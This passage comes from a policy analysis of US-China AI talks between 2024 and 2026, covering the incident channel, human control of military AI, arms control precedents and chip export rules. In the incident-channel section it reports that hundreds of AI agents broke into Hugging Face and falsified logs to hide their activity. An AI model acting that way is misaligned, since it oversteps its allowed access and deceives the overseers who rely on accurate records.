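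Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives a different explanation, which at first sight contradicts Singer's, that technical expertise was "sorely lacking in Geneva". A White House technology official and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Neither delegation came from an institution that could both test frontier models and make decisions about them. The two accounts can both be true if the American experts attended but were not in charge. In that case, sending Chinese engineers would have improved the conversation without giving anyone the power to act on it.

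Both accounts are American, and Singer's is more flattering to Washington. A Chinese participant might not agree that the delegation changed the subject. Because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", the Chinese diplomats may have thought export controls belonged on the agenda.

At the time, the Americans called the meeting "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. ("Candid" is usually diplomatic language for disagreement.) The Americans presented talks on AI risks as part of managing competition responsibly, while the Chinese emphasized carrying out what the two presidents had agreed. Three months later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi met Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in Beijing. The Chinese press release indicated that there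 would be a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, so Beijing, at least, still wanted to continue.

### Two years without talks

The second round never took place. A former US official quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found its view "far more laissez-faire" and its members not particularly interested. He had reason to defend the policy of the government he served, but his account fits what Trump's officials said publicly about AI regulation.

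Asia Society puts more weight on how the talks were staffed, arguing that a channel run by generalists was unlikely to survive a change of president. This may be part of the explanation, but even a dialogue run by both countries' best model testers would have lapsed if one president did not want it.

Washington apparently changed its mind because of Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding security flaws. Anthropic introduced it in the spring of 2026, and it alarmed officials in both capitals. Before Trump's trip to Beijing in May, they quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. A senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a line of communication for AI like those it already had in other areas.

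### Beijing, May 2026

After the summit of 13–15 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to open an official dialogue. The White House released a fact sheet that weekend. Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* describes its contents at some length, including 200 Boeing aircraft, beef plants and poultry, but does not mention an AI dialogue. According to Asia Society, Washington had still not issued a statement matching Beijing's some weeks later.

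Yet *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported that Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements. The two sides had therefore reached an agreement, although only Beijing had put it in writing. Asia Society takes Washington's silence as a sign that it was less prepared for the talks than Beijing. The administration had rejected global governance of AI, so it may also have found it awkward to publicize a dialogue with China on the subject.

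Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, a timetable that China did not confirm. They began after about eighteen weeks. Relations had worsened over the summer. Officials announced no meetings about AI in those months, and on 3 September Xiao still treated the Geneva talks as the last official dialogue.

Preparations continued, however. Singer told ThePrint that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. The Chinese were now asking about extreme risks too, particularly from American models. Two years earlier, Americans had gone to Geneva worried about extreme risks and, by their own account, found the Chinese preoccupied with chips.

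### New York and Washington, September 2026

The second meeting took place in New York on Sunday, 20 September, as part of a round of trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report in China Daily, devotes only its last sentence to AI and doesn't include what anyone said about it.

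Four days later, the commerce ministry called this the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI, although they had already held talks in Geneva. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the fuller wording, which describes it as the first dialogue under the mechanism for economic and trade consultations, meaning that AI had moved from the diplomats to the trade negotiators.

The new talks have more political weight than the Geneva talks did, but it isn't clear that they involve more technical knowledge. He Lifeng is far more senior than the department that represented China in Geneva, and Bessent has the president's confidence. But Asia Society points out that the Treasury has not traditionally been a major player in AI and that Bessent's staff is small. The American government's main testers work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),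 which cannot block a model's release. In June, administration officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations while they put a new executive order into effect. China also lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier models.

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September, and this time both governments published results. China's list had eight items. The White House listed its own in a fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). On AI, they agreed on three things:

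- They would hold a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits.
- They would meet again soon. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), while China's version, in Beijing Review's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), set it for November.
- They would establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

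Wang Yi added a fourth point when he briefed Chinese journalists. According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". That would commit them to doing something together, whereas the published items commit them only to talking. The published American wording contains no equivalent. Nor does the official Chinese list, as Wang (2026), in *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, described it for the Global Times. (The list also covers two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta.)

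Trump stressed what he had not agreed to, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In May the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, had suggested that both countries "check brakes before setting off". Trump also said he was not looking to "open it up" to China, because the United States led by at least a year, which is about twice ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven months. His remarks limit how much technical detail American negotiators could offer, but they don't rule out the incident channel, since a government can report an accident without explaining how the model works.

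Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought these limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He still thought the talks were somewhat useful for helping each government understand the risks.

### "Super intelligence"

The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump says he dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes the technology sound fake. He posted that Xi "seemed to like" the new name.

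China's foreign ministry politely avoided agreeing when asked about this. It said that it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Two days later, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Beijing was ready to continue exchanges through the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Americans call the same talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue.

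The disagreement has done no visible harm so far, because the White House uses "SI" for all AI. It could become a nuisance if officials draft a detailed protocol. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a future AI much more capable than people, and under that definition an agreement about "SI incidents" might not cover a chatbot that helped someone attack a power station. Defining the term in the protocol would solve this if both governments signed the same definition.

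### Two agendas for November

In a speech on 10 November to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American nonprofit, Bessent said that Washington was establishing the dialogue at Trump's direction, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology, as reported in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. After the September summit, he had also mentioned protocols for autonomous agents that nobody can control, and for keeping cyber and biological weapons capabilities away from non-state actors.

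The best public guide to what China wanted is a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. People involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations told the writer of 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that time was short, so the two countries planned to move on to specific problems in November. The commentary sets out three:

1. They would discuss how to classify and grade risks, including what counts as a "major risk" and which kinds of model behavior amount to serious loss of control.
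2. They would settle which incidents a government must report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if it fails to report one.
3. They would put AI governance into a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

This account is more precise than anything the Chinese government had published itself, and it partly answers Xiao's complaint in September that Beijing had not set out an agenda. But it appeared anonymously in state media, so officials can disown it. Both agendas cover incidents and loss of control. Bessent also talked about testing before release, which the Chinese account does not mention. The Chinese account goes further than Bessent's public remarks on duties, because it proposes consequences for a government that fails to report. The third item is probably the hardest for Washington to accept, given Trump's opinion of global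 rules.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the "safety risks" of AI and keep it under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's wording, which has "security risks" instead, presumably because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

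The Chinese readout also mentioned greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for the overall relationship. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry gave no details or timeline for the plan. The ministry's account did not mention chip controls, although a new American rule on chips took effect that same day. Washington had not published its own readout when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* went to press.

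Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The table gives the source of each claim about the four meetings of 2026. "Bessent only" means the claim rests on his interviews or remarks.

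| Meeting | Point | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Open an official AI dialogue | China in writing; Bessent for the US |
| | Keep powerful models from non-state actors | Bessent only |
| | Start within four to eight weeks | Bessent only |
| New York, September | The two sides discussed AI | China in writing; Bessent for the US |
| | The US proposed notices of AI incidents | Bessent only |
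| Washington, September | Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both in writing |
| | Another round by, or in, November | Both in writing |
| | Incident channel | Both in writing |
| | "Super intelligence" as the agreed term | US only |
| | Joint prevention of misuse and abuse | China only (Wang Yi's briefing) |
| Shenzhen, November | Guard against AI risks; keep AI under human control | China only |
| | Humans always involved in military decisions | Bessent only |

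Only the Washington summit produced AI commitments that both governments published. Beijing never agreed to several things that American readers believe it accepted, and Washington never agreed to what Wang Yi promised.

### Did the November round take place?

Nobody outside the two governments seems to know whether the dialogue planned for November took place. By early December, neither government appeared to have said. Around 21 November, Taiwan's United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date and that their teams had held several rounds of preparation, online and in person, on the agenda and participants. Three days later, a caption to Gilad Abiri's commentary in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still described the next dialogue as set for November.

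The silence is odd because the Chinese commerce ministry does announce this sort of meeting. Officials held farm-trade talks in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the ministry publicized them the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). AI is a more delicate subject than market access for farm goods, so the two sides may have preferred to meet quietly. They may also have postponed the meeting. The 27th was the day after Thanksgiving, an unusual day for American officials to negotiate, and only the Taiwanese report gave that date. That report also says the two sides agreed in September to meet again in the fourth quarter, but both had said November, so its other details may be unreliable too.

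Alternatively, the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen may have been the promised exchange. In September, The Korea Times interpreted the White House's wording that way. If so, the two governments met their deadline, but with a few sentences between the presidents instead of the detailed session on grading risks and reporting incidents that Chinese negotiators had apparently planned.

The next obvious occasion is the G20 summit, which Trump is hosting at his golf club near Miami in December. Both he and Xi have said they plan to attend. The outcomes published in September include no AI meeting alongside the summit, and other business will compete for their time, since the trade truce expires in January and Beijing wants to stop the run of new export controls.

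### The incident channel

The published terms of the channel are one sentence long, in which the two countries agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. In the White House version, the term is "SI incidents".

The short descriptions of the arrangement vary. In New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a notification mechanism for incidents related to national security, according to Roytburg. The text agreed days later refers to a "communication channel" and doesn't mention national security. In November, Bessent described a direct line so that either side can promptly warn the other of serious incidents. A notification mechanism would normally oblige a government to notify the other, while a communication channel only gives it a way to do so, and Bessent's November wording also covers only what each side can do. On this evidence, neither government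 has yet promised to notify the other of incidents.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out in mid-November that the public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The full list of what remains unpublished is longer:

- The threshold for an alert. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
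- The people at each end. Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders. Nobody has named an office in either capital.
- The time allowed for a warning and for a reply.
- What a government must disclose, and how the other must protect the information.
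- What each side must do after an alert, for example whether it has to investigate, answer questions or shut down the system responsible.

Triolo's and Chan's thresholds could lead to different outcomes in a case like last summer's intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Nearly 700 agents took part, and they falsified logs to hide what they were doing, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. If they had broken into a Chinese company instead, Triolo's threshold would have required Washington to warn Beijing, but Chan's might not have, since nobody was hurt. Without a warning, Chinese investigators would have been left with falsified logs and an American attacker. In an article quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that it was not mounting a deliberate attack.

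Triolo also points out that a government can't report an incident it hasn't heard about, so both governments would first need to require their own large AI companies to report serious incidents to them.

On 10 November, Bessent was still saying that the two countries were setting up the channel, and there has been no public sign since then that anyone has used or tested it.

| Promise | Confirmed by both governments | Known to be in operation |
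|---|---|---|
| Official AI dialogue | Yes | Partly: one session, in New York |
| Another round by the end of November 2026 | Yes | Unknown |
| Incident channel | Yes | No |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | No (Bessent only) | No |
| Joint prevention of misuse and abuse | No (Wang Yi only) | No |

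## What have the two sides agreed about military AI?

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the two governments' firmest agreement on military AI, because both published it in nearly the same words. Two years later in Shenzhen, Donald Trump and Xi reached an understanding that would cover far more military activity, but only Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described it.

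### The nuclear sentence

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same words in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), except that it said the presidents "stressed" the need instead of affirming it.

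According to the American readout, both leaders also wanted to develop military AI in general "in a prudent and responsible manner", which is too vague to rule anything out. The main Chinese readout omits this. But *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a spokesperson's longer account published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs a few hours later, includes it, so Beijing did accept the point in writing.

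The nuclear sentence is more definite but very narrow. It means that a machine may not decide to launch. By the time a president makes that decision, satellites and radars have detected possible incoming missiles, analysts have judged whether the alarm is real, and planners have drawn up options and matched warheads to targets. The two presidents did not mention AI in any of these jobs. If an AI system wrongly reported an attack and a leader had ten minutes to respond, his order to fire back would still be a human decision.

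Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai writes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2025) that Chinese strategists think AI could make nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) faster and more resilient, and give leaders a better picture of events. They also worry that it could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis, or that an enemy could corrupt the data it learns from. Jiang cites a King's College London study in which advanced models tended to choose nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The simulation doesn't show what real armies have installed, but it is a reason to worry about AI advice as well as AI decisions.

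China is improving its early warning, command and control, and "rapid response", according to the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). The passage does not mention AI, but AI would be most useful in these functions, and the sentence agreed in Lima leaves both countries free to use it there.

Neither leader gave up much by making the promise, since no president wants a machine or a general to start a nuclear war without his approval. Jiang likewise says the principle is meant to secure the national leadership's "absolute control" of the weapons. Even so, the promise took a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. An agreement on how AI may be used in early warning, where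 the two militaries have more to lose, would presumably take longer.

Jiang and CNAS both wanted Trump and Xi to reaffirm the sentence. When Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the three leaders reaffirmed an older sentence, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised dialogues on nuclear risks, Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. AI could come up in those dialogues, though Kang mentions no plan for it.

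### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Bessent gave his account on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Trump's separate meeting with Xi. He actually described the understanding in three ways, all quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI being the administration's name for AI);
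- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These versions would have quite different effects. Suppose a commander orders 200 drones to destroy the air defenses on an island, and software chooses the targets. The third version allows this, because a person launched the operation. The first seems to require a person to help choose each target. Whether the second allows it depends on whether the "action" is the whole raid or a single strike.

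There is no written statement to confirm what the two sides agreed, and Xinhua's account of what Xi told Trump, as quoted by Rediff, does not mention the military. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

Before anyone could check compliance, the two sides would need to define at least two terms, including "major". They could define a major action by the weapon, the number of weapons, the target or the damage. Size is probably the wrong measure, because a small action in the wrong place can start a war. CNAS asks what would happen if one country's autonomous drone ship collided with another country's, or if an AI system launched a cyberattack on the wrong target. Neither would count as major by size. A list of protected targets, such as crewed ships,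 satellites and command centers, would cover more of the cases that matter.

"Involved" is harder to define. A person might approve every target, approve a list of a hundred, watch the system and be ready to stop it, or only give the first order. It also matters how much time and information that person has. An officer who approves a target every ten seconds is involved, but has little chance to judge each one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He warned that unless the limits are clear, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

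Even with definitions, neither side could tell from outside whether the other was keeping the promise. A missile looks the same in flight whether a person or a program picked its target. The evidence would be in software logs, orders and training manuals, which both militaries keep secret. A modest remedy would be for each side to record who approved what and when, and to show the other the relevant record after an incident. Jiang proposes a crisis mechanism for unmanned equipment, perhaps modeled on the way the International Civil Aviation Organization has countries investigate air accidents, and such a mechanism could include this sharing of records.

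### Why China has been wary of limits

Chinese arms control experts learned most of what they know about negotiating from a weak position through their experience with nuclear weapons. China acquired long-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s and for a long time had very few. An enemy who knew their number and location might have hoped to destroy them all in one strike. China therefore kept the number secret, a practice that Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, an essay by a Chinese specialist, calls "quantitative ambiguity". Openness is reassuring and fairly low-risk for the stronger side, but it could have been fatal for China at that time.

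As American sensors and missile defenses improved, China could no longer rely on secrecy alone, so it made its missiles more mobile and later built more of them. It now has an estimated 600 or more warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Chinese experts tend to see this growth as stabilizing, since the United States would have less reason to strike first if it could not escape retaliation. Many Americans see a rival expanding its arsenal while refusing to talk about limits.

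Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing, heard this disagreement at an unofficial dialogue in Shanghai in March 2024. In his account, translated in Yuan and Liu's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, a well-known American scholar said that the United States could tolerate Chinese retaliation with a few warheads, but not with dozens or hundreds. Liu thought this implied that Washington might want to keep the option of striking first, or of threatening to. He also argued that arms control need not mean disarmament. He thought three-way cuts were unfair when the arsenals were so unequal, and preferred measures that lower the risk of war without reducing anyone's weapons.

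Beijing's official position is similar. In the white paper, it says that the countries with the largest arsenals should make deep cuts first, that transparency should be voluntary, and that transparency about "intentions and policies" matters most at present. In other words, China will explain what its weapons are for, but it won't necessarily say how many it has. (It does give some notice of what it does with them. It has an agreement with Russia on announcing missile launches, and it told several countries before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.)

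If Chinese officials think about AI the same way, they will accept rules about conduct well before they accept limits on capability or foreign inspectors. The Lima sentence fits this pattern, since it governs who decides to use nuclear weapons but doesn't require either country to give any up. Xi made the general point at the same meeting, telling Biden that neither country should suppress the other from a "position of strength" or block its development to stay ahead.

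The nuclear record gives little support for the view, which many in Washington hope is right and some in Beijing imply, that China will become more open once it has caught up. China has far more warheads than it used to, but its white paper on arms control disappointed readers who wanted more detail about them. Rust (2025) wrote in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* that such detail was "never likely". However, China is still far behind the United States in warheads and only months behind in AI, so AI might be a fairer test of this view.

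On 27 November 2025, China published the white paper, its first on arms control since 2005. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* compares it with its two predecessors and finds that the range of subjects changed the most. The 1995 paper concentrated on disarmament, weapons of mass destruction and conventional forces, and the 2005 paper added missiles and an arms race in space. The 2025 paper has a chapter on "leading international security governance in emerging fields", which include AI, space and cyberspace.

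Jiang takes the new chapter as a sign that China will be more active on arms control for new technologies. But he writes that Beijing sees the danger as coming less from the technologies than from the "unilateralism of specific countries". The white paper blames much of the world's insecurity on "a certain country", unnamed, that has alliances in the Asia-Pacific and has repeatedly left treaties. An American negotiator could find the chapter useful as proof that military AI is an approved subject, but it is less promising as a basis for a joint text.

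### Two ways to build on the Lima sentence

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests both expanding and deepening the nuclear sentence. Sun (2026) makes the proposal in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, published while Trump was in Beijing in May.

To expand the agreement, China and the United States would persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, and perhaps take it to the United Nations. They could also extend the principle to other weapons with a strong deterrent effect, once experts in Track 2 talks had worked out which ones. Jiang would go further and include countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China could talk to Pakistan, and the United States to India and possibly Israel and North Korea. He thinks these countries may run a greater risk of losing control.

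Deepening the agreement would mean breaking nuclear operations and possible conflicts into steps, from deploying a weapon to deciding to fire it, and asking what could go wrong with AI at each one. The two governments would then agree on red lines. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command "unrealistic" and thinks both sides should also consider AI's benefits, so he has in mind limits on particular uses. For example, a red line for early warning might require a person to check any AI system's report of an attack against a second sensor before it reaches a leader.

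Sun does not list any red lines, but Jiang suggests some. The two countries could promise not to attack the AI systems in each other's nuclear command, including by poisoning their data. This is difficult because such networks also carry ordinary military and civilian traffic, so an attacker might hit them accidentally. They could also ban nuclear weapons on unmanned vehicles, beginning with disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. Jiang also reports that some Chinese experts argue a policy of never using nuclear weapons first would relieve much of the time pressure that makes AI attractive. China says it already has such a policy, so Washington would have to change much more than Beijing.

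Expanding the principle from two governments to five would probably be easier than agreeing on red lines, but it would do less for safety, because promising that a person will make the final decision requires little of any government. Red lines would begin to limit the uses of AI that the Lima sentence left open, and each military would have to ask its own engineers what they had built before it could accept those limits.

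CNAS also wants experts to work out what human control of nuclear weapons requires in practice, but it would move faster than Sun. It would have Trump and Xi start talks on conventional weapons as well and hand the details to their militaries. Sun advises against "rushing into substantive military dialogues" while the two sides trust each other so little. If Bessent's description of the Shenzhen understanding is accurate, the two sides went straight to the subject Sun wanted to postpone, and did so without experts.

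### How they signed and voted elsewhere

The US and China have had several chances to support human control of weapons at multilateral meetings. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) end in nonbinding declarations, and the UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input.

| Text | Date | China | United States |
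|---|---|---|---|
| First REAIM declaration | 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| First UN resolution on autonomous weapons | December 2023 | Abstained | In favor |
| UN committee resolution on autonomous weapons | November 2025 | Abstained | Against |
| Third REAIM declaration | February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The first REAIM text called for responsible military AI, and 60 countries supported it, though Russia did not, according to *New Rules for Military AI*. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed.

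The Chinese delegate there, Li Chijiang, had spoken warmly of "human-centered" military AI. He said that China would keep its weapons under human control, stay out of an AI arms race and maintain "policy transparency", similar to the openness that the white paper offers on nuclear weapons. The government readout reproduced in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* does not explain why China refused to sign, but Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, gave reasons. He wrote that the declaration was vague and could entrench Western dominance, and that China, which is catching up fast, needs room to develop and deploy its own military AI. He accused the United States of refusing to sign in order to protect its lead. By his account, both countries stayed out partly because a rule might slow them down, and each also feared that the other would sign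 and cheat.

In UN votes on autonomous weapons, the US position has changed more than China's. China was among the 11 countries that abstained in December 2023, when 152 countries passed the first resolution, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). Two years later, 156 countries supported a resolution urging faster work on rules. China abstained again, while the United States, now under Trump, joined Russia in voting against it.

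China can afford to abstain because its own position commits it to very little. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) explains that Beijing supports a binding treaty on autonomous weapons "when conditions are ripe", meaning once everyone agrees on definitions and scope. In a 2022 paper, it proposed banning only weapons that meet all five of these conditions:

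1. They are lethal.
2. They are fully autonomous, so nobody can intervene while they operate.
3. Nobody can switch them off.
4. They strike indiscriminately.
5. They evolve in ways that nobody controls.

A lethal drone with an off switch would not be banned, because the third condition is that the weapon cannot be switched off. It would need only "appropriate" human involvement, which could mean a supervisor watching a screen. Hardly any army would want a weapon that met all five conditions, so the ban would barely restrict China.

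After slow UN talks on autonomous weapons, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 that government experts would spend two years developing an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate" in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks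 on AI killer robots* (2026).

Campaigners mostly blamed Russia and the United States. Before the conference, the group Lex International named Russia, the United States, India and Israel as the main opponents of negotiations, as quoted in Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. China was not on the list, but it doesn't have to oppose a treaty whose definitions it can keep debating indefinitely.

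The Geneva decision came a day after Bessent's interview. So in the same week, Washington praised an oral agreement to keep people in military decisions and opposed binding rules on the subject. These positions are compatible because the Shenzhen understanding is not binding.

### Would Beijing sign in order to cheat?

Some Americans think that even loose agreements of this kind are a trap. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish think tank, argue that China has a strong preference for AI arms control, for two reasons. First, Beijing "intends to cheat". American courts would enforce an agreement on American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure that nobody enforced it in China. Second, China is behind, so it gains if everyone else slows down. (The authors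 disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of their section on the current state of AI.)

Their evidence for the first reason is weak. They say that China has taken the benefits of trade agreements and avoided the obligations, but their concrete example is an article on the decline of the American telecoms industry. They also compare China to Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and to the Soviet Union. These comparisons show that states sometimes cheat on arms control, but not that China plans to. Finally, they point to an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about thirty organizations and broke into roughly four. The campaign is good evidence of what Beijing will do with AI when no AI agreement is in force.

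A better example is the 2015 US-China agreement on cybersecurity, which CNAS says China complied with poorly. CNAS treats this as a reason for vigilance but still recommends talks. Chinese experts have their own grievances about American promises. According to the Brookings essay, China showed American scientists around its nuclear weapons laboratory and test site in the early 1990s, and the United States then withdrew an offer to let Chinese scientists visit the Nevada test site. This was less serious than breaking a treaty, but the essay says it left Chinese organizers worried that Washington would do it again.

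China's record also fits poorly with a plan to sign and cheat. A government with that plan would sign most of what it was offered, particularly texts without inspectors or penalties. China instead abstained in New York and declined to sign in A Coruña. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that Beijing wants to write the rules itself, and they do point to WAICO, but WAICO deals only with civilian AI. The weapons ban that China did draft would leave it very little to cheat on, so the greater danger is that Chinese-drafted rules would require nothing.

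Their second reason is more persuasive. China does want the leading country to move first. For example, it asks Washington and Moscow to cut their nuclear arsenals before it discusses its own. An American negotiator should expect Chinese proposals to restrain the United States more than China, and expect the Chinese to think American proposals do the reverse.

Dodge and Hochberg are also right that military AI is very hard to inspect. They observe that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could count. Jin made a similar point about the REAIM declaration, and Jiang admits that his own proposals "fall far short of ideal credible and verifiable assurances". Even if Beijing acted in good faith, it would have the same trouble proving that it had kept its word.

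How much the lack of verification matters depends on how tempting it is to cheat. A leader who secretly let a machine decide on nuclear war would be giving away his own power, so each side has a selfish reason to keep the Lima promise even if nobody is checking. With drones, if letting software fire without waiting for a person wins battles, both armies will be tempted to remove the person, which the Shenzhen understanding, at least in Bessent's broadest version, is meant to prevent.

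## Should chip exports and model copying be part of a safety deal?

The US Treasury leads the American side of the AI talks with China, and it also helped write the newest limits on China's access to chips. The Commerce Department released those limits on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and its export control bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written them (BIS, 2026). Chinese officials are therefore discussing AI safety with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent while his department tries to reduce China's computing power. American experts disagree about whether this helps the talks, harms them or makes little difference.

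### Where the controls stand

A Chinese company that wants to use advanced American chips can try to buy them for use in China, buy them through a subsidiary abroad, or rent time on them in someone else's data center. During 2026 the US government made it easier to buy chips for use in China and began trying to block the other two routes.

Until January, American officials presumed that they would refuse licenses to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China. They now review each application individually, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The seller must show that the exports won't leave American customers short, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chip. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the upper limits are a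 memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" (the government's measure of computing power) of 21,000. The US government takes a 25% fee. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, and Washington has never let China buy Blackwell, the generation in between.

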